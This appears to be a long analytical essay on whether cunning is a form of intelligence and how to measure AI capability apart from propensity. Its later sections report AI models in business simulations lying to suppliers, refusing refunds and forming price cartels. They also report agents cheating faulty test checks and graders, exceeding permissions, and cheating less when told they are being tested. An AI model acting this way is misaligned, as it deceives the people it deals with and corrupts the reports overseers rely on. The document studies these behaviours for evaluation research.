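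The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so intelligence and good behaviour could still go together in practice.

If the thesis is true, a swindler and a saint can be equally intelligent, as the argument from cunning requires. But the thesis also raises a problem for Legg and Hutter's score. If ability is independent of goals, a good measure of ability should give the same result whatever the agent wants. Their score depends on what the agent wants, because an agent that cares about something besides reward will sometimes give up reward to get it.

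In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the orthogonality thesis holds only for a narrow kind of intelligence. They call it instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, and count Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. They think general intelligence also includes the ability to step back from a task and reconsider its goal. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Unlike a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, a general has to keep deciding which battles matter and may accept losing one to win the war.

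Müller and Cannon mainly criticise the argument that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, but one of their examples is directly about cunning. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such systems suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, yet they seem to assume it could never think that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. To think of bribery at all, the program must be able to look beyond the game, and they see no reason why it should not also question its goal.

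Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that being able to consider a thought differs from accepting it. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list also includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For an agent that values only winning at Go, "utility" means games won, so on that reading the thought is false, and a very intelligent agent would reject it.

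Häggström argues that an agent will judge any new goal by the goal it already has. A machine whose only goal is to produce paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it led to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its goal. It would switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it and every paperclip that AI came across unless it did, and promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips in return, because switching would then lead to more paperclips. Häggström therefore thinks that we can regard all intelligence as instrumental, although he accepts that objective moral truths might complicate the argument.

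Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that even excellent moral reasoning need not make an agent behave well. A professor of ethics might give very good advice and feel no urge to follow it. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without being somewhat motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards this view. Dung points out that if they are right, the professor's judgments are not sincere moral judgments, but such a professor could still exist and be just as clever. He also notes that developers can train AI systems to excel at maximising almost any reward, including a meaningless one.

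Dung discusses some contrary evidence from the philosopher Peter Railton, who draws on research into the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. If so, agents with no moral sense would tend to be less capable in other ways too. Dung accepts that this would make a highly intelligent but immoral agent less likely, though still possible.

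*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values more generally. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect living things to have values, but not to expect those values to be kind. An animal that needs food may become good at finding it, sharing it or stealing it.

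Häggström and Dung seem to have the stronger argument about what is possible, but Müller and Cannon are right that reflecting on goals is an ability that someone can be better or worse at. An evaluator could test how well an agent notices that two goals conflict, or foresees that a plan will hurt someone, without assuming that the agent will then act decently.

Ordinary judgments of intelligence are a biased guide to whether cunning is a form of intelligence. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and found that people infer moral qualities from a machine's intelligence. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI system as more moral after reading that a breakthrough had rapidly made it more intelligent. More capable AI systems do currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but Myers and Everett attribute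 this largely to deliberate safety training.

People also infer competence from moral character. Myers and Everett describe earlier research by Stellar and Willer, in which participants judged people who had acted immorally to be less competent, even though the participants said moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. This may be one reason people hesitate to call a swindler intelligent, however well the swindler reasons.

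### Selfishness and short-sightedness

Chen makes a related criticism of a proposal by the AI researcher David Silver and colleagues, arguing that defining intelligence as reward maximisation favours selfish and short-sighted agents. Chen discusses Legg and Hutter separately, but the criticism may also apply to Legg and Hutter's score, since it too adds up reward.

Chen's argument about short-sightedness uses the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can have a treat now or a larger one later. If we measure reward at every moment, a child who grabs the treat looks better than one who waits. If we measure only the final result, the child who waits does better, but we cannot tell whether the child foresaw the larger treat or made a lucky mistake.

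Legg and Hutter count the total reward over an agent's whole future, so two marshmallows later beat one now. Testing the child in more than one environment helps to distinguish foresight from luck. Suppose that one experimenter has kept earlier promises and will return with two marshmallows, while another has broken them and will take the single marshmallow away. The results might be:

| Child | Reliable experimenter | Unreliable experimenter | Total |
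|---|---|---|---|
| Always grabs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always waits | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Waits only for the reliable one | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The child who thinks ahead scores highest, so the charge of short-sightedness doesn't apply to a measure that adds up reward over many environments, though it would apply to a test that stopped too early.

A child who takes the single marshmallow may understand the offer perfectly and just want it now. Romero and colleagues list temporal discounting, the tendency to value rewards less the later they come, as a propensity. Total reward therefore depends on patience as well as foresight.

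Chen offers much less support for the charge of selfishness, which the word "reward" may make sound more plausible than it is. An environment can return reward for feeding a stranger as easily as for robbing one. An agent that always helps others, or always harms them, loses reward in environments that reward the opposite. The agents that score best will do either, depending on what earns reward, so they are pliable, which is not quite the same as being selfish.

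Chen still has a point, because an agent that cares about others for their own sake will sometimes give up reward to help them. How much this lowers its score depends on what the test's designers reward. Suppose a lie earns a seller an extra $500 and costs the customer $800. The lie raises the seller's score if the test counts only revenue, but lowers it by 300 points if the test adds a point for each dollar of revenue and subtracts one for each dollar the customer loses.

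### Two kinds of success curve

Changing the rewards in this way still leaves ability and inclination mixed together in one number. The alternative is to estimate them separately.

Psychologists already have a method for estimating capability. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that predict how likely someone is to succeed on a test question, or "item", from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from a common version:

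P(success) = S(a(θ − b)), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the agent's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a controls how sharply the chance of success changes when capability and difficulty are close. If a is 1, an agent with a capability of 3 has a 50% chance of success at difficulty 3, an 88% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 5. More capability always improves the agent's chances.

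For propensities, which an agent can also have too much of, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a two-sided curve. They give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A × S(a′(θ − l)) × S(a′(u − θ))

In this formula, θ is the agent's level of the propensity. The product of the two curves would always stay below 1 without some correction, even in the middle of the range, and the shortfall would be worse for narrow ranges. A rescales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. The adjusted slope a′ is steeper for narrow ranges, which keeps the chance of success at either limit close to 50%. If r is half the width of the range, the corrections are

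a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / S(a′r)²

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers red to blue and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot contains $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to failure. If the blue pot contains $200, the agent can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. An agent with no preference for red should succeed every time in either case.

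When an agent cannot have too much of a propensity, the upper limit goes to infinity and the formula becomes the one-sided curve. The same framework can therefore describe capabilities as traits of this kind.

### The communicator who seldom manipulates

The two curves help explain why the skilled communicator described by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who seldom manipulates people, does badly at persuasion. Suppose a sales task calls for a level of manipulation between 1 and 3, because the customer ignores gentler appeals and sees through cruder ones. With a slope of 1, the formula gives an agent at level 2 a 100% chance of success and an agent at level 0 a 7% chance.

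Suppose also that both agents communicate well enough to succeed 90% of the time when manipulation is irrelevant, and that we can multiply the two probabilities.

| Task | Manipulative agent (level 2) | Honest agent (level 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade a reluctant customer | 90% | 6% |
| Explain a recipe clearly | 90% | 90% |

The recipe task shows that the honest agent can communicate well, although it would seem a poor communicator if we looked only at persuasion. To separate capability from propensity, evaluators need some tasks where the propensity affects performance and some where it does not.

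Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn against confusing tasks where a propensity is irrelevant with tasks that require a neutral level of it. Fair hiring requires an agent with very little gender bias, but that bias doesn't affect how well an agent does long division.

The estimate of an agent's propensity is the value of θ that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable. In a simulation where the true level was −1.5, this method gave −1.51. A cruder method, which chose the level with the highest success rate among the tasks whose ranges included it, gave −1.09.

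### What the experiments found

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer questions one knows nothing about. For each, they used about 250 multiple-choice questions, kept easy so that a lack of capability would not affect the answers. The language model GPT-4.1 rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, the range of propensity that each question called for.

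Twelve language models answered the questions, first with no special instructions and then with seven prompts that told them to show levels of the propensity ranging from one extreme to the other. If the method works, the measured level should rise and fall with the level in the prompt.

In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the two levels was at least 0.9. This is some evidence of construct validity, because the method detected changes that the researchers had tried to produce. Results were worse for introversion, where only four of the twelve models reached 0.9 and one had a correlation of 0.12. The models also differed when they had no special instructions. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.10, on the cautious side.

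The researchers then asked whether propensities help to predict success. They used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half the passages did not contain the answer, and for those the model was supposed to say that it could not answer. For each model, the researchers used a statistical classifier to predict which questions the model would get right. They first gave the classifier ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, then added ratings of the propensities the question called for.

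They scored the predictions on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect predictions get 1. Ratings for ultracrepidarianism improved the average score a little, whatever the models' instructions:

| Instructions to the models | Capability ratings only | With ultracrepidarianism added |
|---|---|---|
| Be diffident | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Be overconfident | 0.670 | 0.689 |

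They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including law school and college admission tests, none of which was designed around a propensity. When the classifier had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, propensity ratings improved its score by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. On benchmarks it had never seen, the ratings improved its score by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models.

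These gains are small, but exam questions give an agent few opportunities to benefit from its character. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when AI systems deal with others or act over longer periods, as a swindler does. Their experiments did not test this or include manipulation among the four propensities, so the skilled communicator is still a hypothetical example.

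### Scales for antisocial propensities

The battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 does cover manipulation. Its 28 rating scales, or rubrics, fall into five groups:

- Survival (2 scales): risk aversion and temporal discounting.
- Needs (4): for example, the need for power.
- Personality (5): the standard "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion.
- Influence (7): cooperativeness, competitiveness, altruism, narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and ultracrepidarianism.
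- Values (10): for example, benevolence and tradition.

Cooperativeness and competitiveness have separate scales because an agent can be high on both, as in team games. In one example from the cooperativeness scale, an agent can process data in an hour on a shared computing cluster. Working alone would take five hours, so the agent would miss a deadline and lose a $500 fee. Only a strong preference for independence should lead it to reject the cluster.

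A language model used the scales to write 8,376 test questions, each with an intended range. A second model rated the range for each question without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and for 83.2% they differed by no more than one level at either end. Exact agreement was 62.1% for cooperativeness but 6.2% for psychopathy.

These figures show that two language models interpreted the scales in roughly the same way, but not that the scales measure what their names suggest. Romero and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about the right ranges, and they did not use the battery to measure the propensities of any AI system. The two-sided curve was chosen to detect both too much and too little of a propensity, but every intended range extends to one end of the scale, so no question was meant to detect both.

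Better scales may not help evaluators measure capabilities that an agent holds back. If an agent never deceives anyone, we cannot infer from its behaviour whether it could. Evaluators can ask it to play a liar, much as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told models to adopt a propensity. But when they told Llama 3.2 to answer questions beyond its knowledge, its measured tendency to do so stayed below neutral. They could not tell whether the model was unable to follow the instruction or was resisting it.

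## Whether deceptive and rule-breaking agents really score higher

The argument from cunning assumes that antisocial conduct sometimes raises an agent's score, as it did in the invented car markets. Whether it does so in practice depends on whom the agent deals with and how they respond. Researchers have studied this in simple games, people, and AI systems that run simulated businesses.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

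In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. These are the most common payoffs in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*. Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators.

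A defector is a simple example of an antisocial agent because it profits at a trusting partner's expense, though it need not lie. Suppose a match lasts ten rounds. Some partners always cooperate, and the rest play tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move.

An agent that always defects earns 5 points a round against an unconditional cooperator, or 50 over ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, when both players defect, for a total of 14. An agent that plays tit-for-tat earns 30 against either partner, because nobody defects. If a fraction p of the partners cooperate unconditionally, the constant defector averages 50p + 14(1 − p) points. This is more than 30 only if p is above 4/9, or about 44%.

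Unlike these two agents, a third, the prober, tests what kind of partner it has. It defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If the partner also cooperates in the second round, the prober defects for the rest of the match. If the partner retaliates, the prober cooperates from then on.

| Agent | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Average if 20% cooperate unconditionally | Average if 60% do |
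|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 50 | 14 | 21.2 | 35.6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Prober | 48 | 29 | 32.8 | 40.4 |

The prober beats tit-for-tat if more than about 5% of partners cooperate unconditionally, and it beats the constant defector unless more than about 88% do. So exploitation can raise an agent's score, but mostly if the agent chooses whom to exploit. Like the car seller who lies only when it's profitable, the prober succeeds because it both learns and is willing to exploit others.

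Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner within a match, and it loses 14 to 9 against the constant defector. But it won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between strategies proposed by theorists. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, the champions in later research were also largely cooperative.

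Cooperation is harder to sustain if the players know when the game will end. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 points instead of 30. If both players expect a defection in the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning works back to the first. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, an outcome where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that cooperation becomes feasible when players can't anticipate how long the game will last. A test with a known last day may therefore reward betrayal more than an open-ended one would.

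### Extortion

The prober stops trying to exploit a partner that retaliates. In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that can exploit even a partner who adapts to them. They belong to a class called zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses this to take the larger share of any gain above 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection.

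One such strategy gains three times as much as its partner. It cooperates with these probabilities, depending on what happened in the previous round:

- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if only the partner defected
- 7/26 if only the extortioner defected
- 0 if both defected

Against a partner who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or 3.73 points a round, while its partner averages (7 × 3)/11, or 1.91. Their gains above 1 are 2.73 and 0.91. Any increase in the partner's average raises the extortioner's by three times as much, and the partner scores highest by always cooperating.

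The extortioner needs to remember only one round and look up one of four probabilities. Its high payoff is not evidence that it understands its partner, because Press and Dyson did the reasoning. In this respect it resembles Block's lookup table, although it is much smaller.

Extortion does badly against a partner who won't give in. A partner playing tit-for-tat, for example, keeps the two players' average payoffs equal over a long game. The extortioner's gain must still be three times its partner's, and two equal gains can have that ratio only if both are zero, so both players average 1 point a round. The same happens when two extortioners meet.

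*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) shows that when successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out, extortion does not succeed unless the population is very small. Generous strategies, which accept a smaller payoff than their partner's when cooperation breaks down, do well, and many of them resist replacement by other strategies. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) similarly finds that extortioners don't last, but adds that they can help cooperation to evolve.

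Population size matters because evolution favors agents that score higher than the rest of their population. In a population of two, an agent that scores 14 against 9 wins, even though both could have earned 30 by cooperating. In a large population, 14 is a poor score because pairs of cooperators are earning 30 each.

A test can create the same incentive by rewarding agents for beating a partner. In the ten-round game, a bonus of more than 16 points for outscoring the partner would make constant defection score higher than tit-for-tat, even if every partner played tit-for-tat. In experiments, extortion persisted when players earned extra for out-competing their partner.

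People don't always resist extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments that paired people with computer players. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people see less point in punishing a program than a person.

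The evolutionary results therefore show only that exploitation tends to undermine itself when its victims can be replaced or can learn, not that it always fails. *Outlearning extortioners* examines "unbending" strategies. If an extortioner adapts its own play, these strategies can lead it towards a fairer split.

### Tests that contain other agents

Under Legg and Hutter's weights, social situations hardly affect an agent's score. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues objected that this leaves out much of what intelligence is for. They drew on biological evolution to propose the Darwin-Wallace distribution, in which environments contain other agents that have also evolved. Nobody could compute it, so they also suggested a practical version that builds tests in stages. Agents certified at one level of intelligence become the other participants in the test for the next level.

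This would be a more realistic test, but it would also give deceit and exploitation much more influence on the score. An agent's score would also depend on which other agents were in the test. In the ten-round game, the constant defector scores lower than tit-for-tat if 20% of partners cooperate unconditionally and higher if 60% do, though neither agent changes. Building tests in stages could make this problem worse. If exploiters do well in the first stage, the second stage will measure how well agents cope with exploiters. To interpret such scores, we would need to know how the other agents behave as well as how intelligent they are.

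### Intelligence and antisocial behaviour in people

If antisocial behaviour depended on high intelligence, people with antisocial personalities would tend to do well on intelligence tests. Psychologists have studied this for three traits they call the dark triad: narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), Machiavellianism, and psychopathy (impulsiveness with little empathy or remorse).

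In a 2013 meta-analysis of 48 independent samples, O'Boyle and colleagues tested two opposing hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis predicts that more intelligent people are more inclined to exploit others, while the compensatory hypothesis predicts that less intelligent people resort to manipulation because they can't get ahead by ability. The correlations were generally close to zero, so neither got much support. A 2022 meta-analysis by Michels also found weak relationships at most. Even a correlation of 0.1, in either direction, would account for only 1% of the differences between people.

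These studies mainly measure how inclined people are to manipulate others, so they don't show whether intelligent people are better at it when they try. An earlier meta-analysis by O'Boyle and other colleagues found that people with more Machiavellianism or psychopathy tended to do their jobs slightly worse. That is evidence against a general advantage for manipulative people, although they may care more about pay or promotion than about the quality of their work.

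Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos studied success more directly in 2019, using repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They split participants into two halves by score on an abstract reasoning test, and people played only against others in their own half. Both halves cooperated at similar rates at first, but over time cooperation rose to almost 100% in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. The gap built up from small but persistent differences in how players responded when a partner cooperated.

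The more intelligent groups earned more because mutual cooperation pays better than mutual defection. The difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers made each match likely to end sooner, which reduced the future benefits of cooperating, so the more intelligent players weren't simply nicer. Intelligence seems to have helped people see when cooperation was worth it. But more and less intelligent players never played each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a clever player would have exploited a less clever one.

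### AI agents in games and simulated businesses

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to record both reward and conduct in AI agents. It consists of 134 text adventure games whose scenes the researchers labelled for harms such as deception and physical violence, so every playthrough produced a record of misconduct as well as a score. Agents trained only to score points tended to behave badly. However, the researchers could steer language models towards less harmful choices while keeping much of their success, so reward and good conduct conflicted only partly.

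More recent evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version of the company's main test, which gave a language model a simulated vending machine to manage. At that time, all the models sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to character, such as forgetting orders or misreading delivery schedules.

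The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each model $500 and one simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. According to the instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can compete, trade or fix prices.

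Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both earnings and conduct. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its written reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. The balances below are averages from the version of the benchmark without rivals. The GPT models are from OpenAI and the Claude models are from Anthropic.

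| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |
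| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices accurately |

The models at the top and bottom of the table both have a record of honesty, so honesty alone is a poor predictor of rank. GPT-6 Astra did very well on this test without lying. Lying could still be useful, since Astra may be a better manager in other ways and might have earned even more if it had lied.

Comparing successive models from one company reduces this problem but does not remove it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Likewise, Opus 5.5 formed no cartels, unlike Opus 5, and earned $1,947 less. But these two models' earnings come from the version of the benchmark without rivals, where cartels are impossible, so the change in behavior toward cartels cannot explain the drop. The drop may be due to chance, since Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for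 Opus 5's average.

### What the misconduct was worth

Individual deals show more clearly what a lie can earn. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier refused its request for a price of $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, a difference of $350 per 1,000 sodas.

Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had used similar tactics. Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings, describes how Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by falsely claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from a single supplier. It also refused refunds, which it said saved it hundreds of dollars over the year. Those savings were useful relative to its average balance of about $8,000, but much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

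We also can't assume that honesty would have cost the model the full amount. According to Andon Labs, the most successful models tend to get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers, and neither requires lying. The most informative comparison would be between runs of the same model that differ only in whether it is allowed to deceive people.

Misconduct towards rivals is riskier because they can respond. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells an Arena game in which every model was paying $1.50 for a bottle of water. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. The cut took one cent from Sol's 65-cent margin, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus matched the price, and Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. As in the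 ten-round game, the first betrayal brought a large gain and the victim soon retaliated.

Other models have colluded with more success. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another Claude model that formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. A cartel can benefit every seller in it because customers pay the higher prices. If the test counts only the sellers' balances, all their scores can rise.

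Other propensities also affect scores. In November 2026, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The model suspected it was taking a test and even recalled details of the benchmark from a paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, it thought the bankruptcy was staged. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. Its knowledge of the test seems to have made it too wary to trade well.

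Caution had the opposite effect in a newer test with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Andon Labs had three models run five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales, partly because it spent so little on advertising. A model that spent nothing would presumably have beaten all three.

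### Cheating the scoring

A model that lies to a supplier still has to sell drinks to make money. Its final balance correctly measures its earnings, even if we object to its methods. An agent can also get a high score by tampering with the scoring or exploiting a flaw in it, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The score then doesn't show how well the agent did the task.

Suppose a programming test has 100 problems, but faulty automatic checks reject correct code on ten of them. An honest agent that solves 80% of the other 90 problems scores 72. A less capable agent solves 70% of those 90, which earns it 63 points, but it also writes code that tricks the ten faulty checks, so it scores 73 and ranks first.

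In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used faulty checks like these to study when AI agents cheat, in 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test, and its instructions forbade the only way to pass that test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

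Among agents running on one of OpenAI's models, 7% cheated when working alone. In another experiment, single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents had an empty team record and no such sentence, they cheated in 4 of 68 cases. Many agents seem to have treated the sentence as permission to cheat, although it didn't lift the ban on cheating.

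Other agents' behaviour had an even larger effect. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. The rate was 4% when the record contained only honest work. Vaid also compared several models before and after a single accepted cheat appeared in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
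| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The models stayed the same throughout, so a rise in the number of passed tests would not be evidence that they had become better at programming. It might reflect a change in their propensity to cheat, but agents could also learn how to cheat from the record. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only its label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most still copied one labelled as rejected, which suggests that both the approval and the method mattered.

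Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test instead. Recognising that a test is wrong takes some understanding, but an automatic scorer would count each of these cases as a failure. The result may not hold in other settings, since *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on a different set of tasks.

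Cheating can affect scores by very different amounts. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's result on one benchmark from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detection system found three more cases of cheating. The technology website tbreak describes a much larger effect in a group of AI agents that had 37 genuine mathematical proofs when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The group used the flaw to get the remaining 34 problems accepted in 27 minutes, which would have nearly doubled a score based on accepted proofs. About a quarter of the agents objected, some by checking the fake proofs or warning the others, but they had no way to stop the rest.

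More capable models don't necessarily break more rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether models exceed their permissions when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while the more capable Astra never did. Astra's ability to finish more tasks honestly may not fully explain this difference, since some of the tasks may have had no honest solution.

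Evaluators can test for cheating separately, using tasks that nobody can pass honestly and counting every pass as a warning sign, but some models now behave differently when they know they are being tested. On one task that invited cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment was small and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that making a test's purpose obvious could lead evaluators to greatly underestimate how often a model cheats.

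## Level of capability and generality as separate quantities

On the faulty programming test, the honest agent scored 72 and the less capable agent that cheated scored 73, so from the totals alone they look almost equally good. Averages can mislead even when no agent cheats, because they don't show how hard the tasks were or how evenly the agent succeeded on them.

An agent might solve every task in the easier half of a difficulty range and none in the harder half. It would score 90% on a test with 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, but 10% on a test with 10 easy tasks and 90 hard ones. The difference comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

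An average also counts a failure on a trivial task the same as a failure on the hardest one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes language models as having "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error. A model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because people cannot tell where the holes are.

One remedy is to penalise uneven scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, starts from an existing framework that scores AI systems from 0 to 100 in ten areas, such as mathematics and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-5 averages 58 despite scoring 0 for storing long-term memories. Fourati recalculates the total using other kinds of mean that give low scores more influence. An agent with scores of 90 and 10 in two areas has an ordinary mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, while an agent with 50 in both gets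 50 each time. Averaging over a range of such means lowers GPT-5's total to 24. This reveals the unevenness, but it treats the ten scores as comparable, when a low score could reflect a weakness in the agent or just a harder test.

### Two agents with the same average

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) build difficulty into the measure from the start. They illustrate the problem with two agents and six tasks of four questions each. Both agents answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly, an average of 0.625.

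Agent A gets two or three questions right in every task. Agent B gets all or nearly all right in four tasks and none in the other two. The variance of their task scores (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.016 for A and 0.203 for B. A is more general by this standard because its scores vary less across tasks.

But the variance depends on how we group the questions. If we treat the 24 questions separately, the variance is about 0.234 for both agents. Grouping them by kind of problem shows that A fails every problem of one kind, whether easy or hard. B is consistently good on easy questions, but its success falls sharply as the questions get harder.

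Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, compare a calculator that can multiply only even numbers with an ordinary pocket calculator. The first would not seem very general. The pocket calculator seems general even though it fails on every number too long for it to handle. Agent A resembles the even-number calculator, and agent B resembles the pocket calculator.

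On this view, a fully general agent succeeds on all tasks up to some level of difficulty. An agent with limited resources can therefore be general up to its limit, which answers the objection from Goldfeder and colleagues that no finite agent can be good at everything.

### The curve and its two numbers

To measure this, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot an agent's success against difficulty. If h is a level of difficulty, ψ(h) is the agent's average success on tasks at that level, from 0 to 1. They call the result an agent characteristic curve. Capability is the area under it:

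Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The integral runs over all difficulties from zero upwards and gives every level equal weight, however many questions the test has at that level. The agent that scored 90% on one test and 10% on the other therefore has the same capability on both.

Generality depends on where the successes lie. The first step is to weight each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Spread (S) and generality (Γ) are then

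S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S

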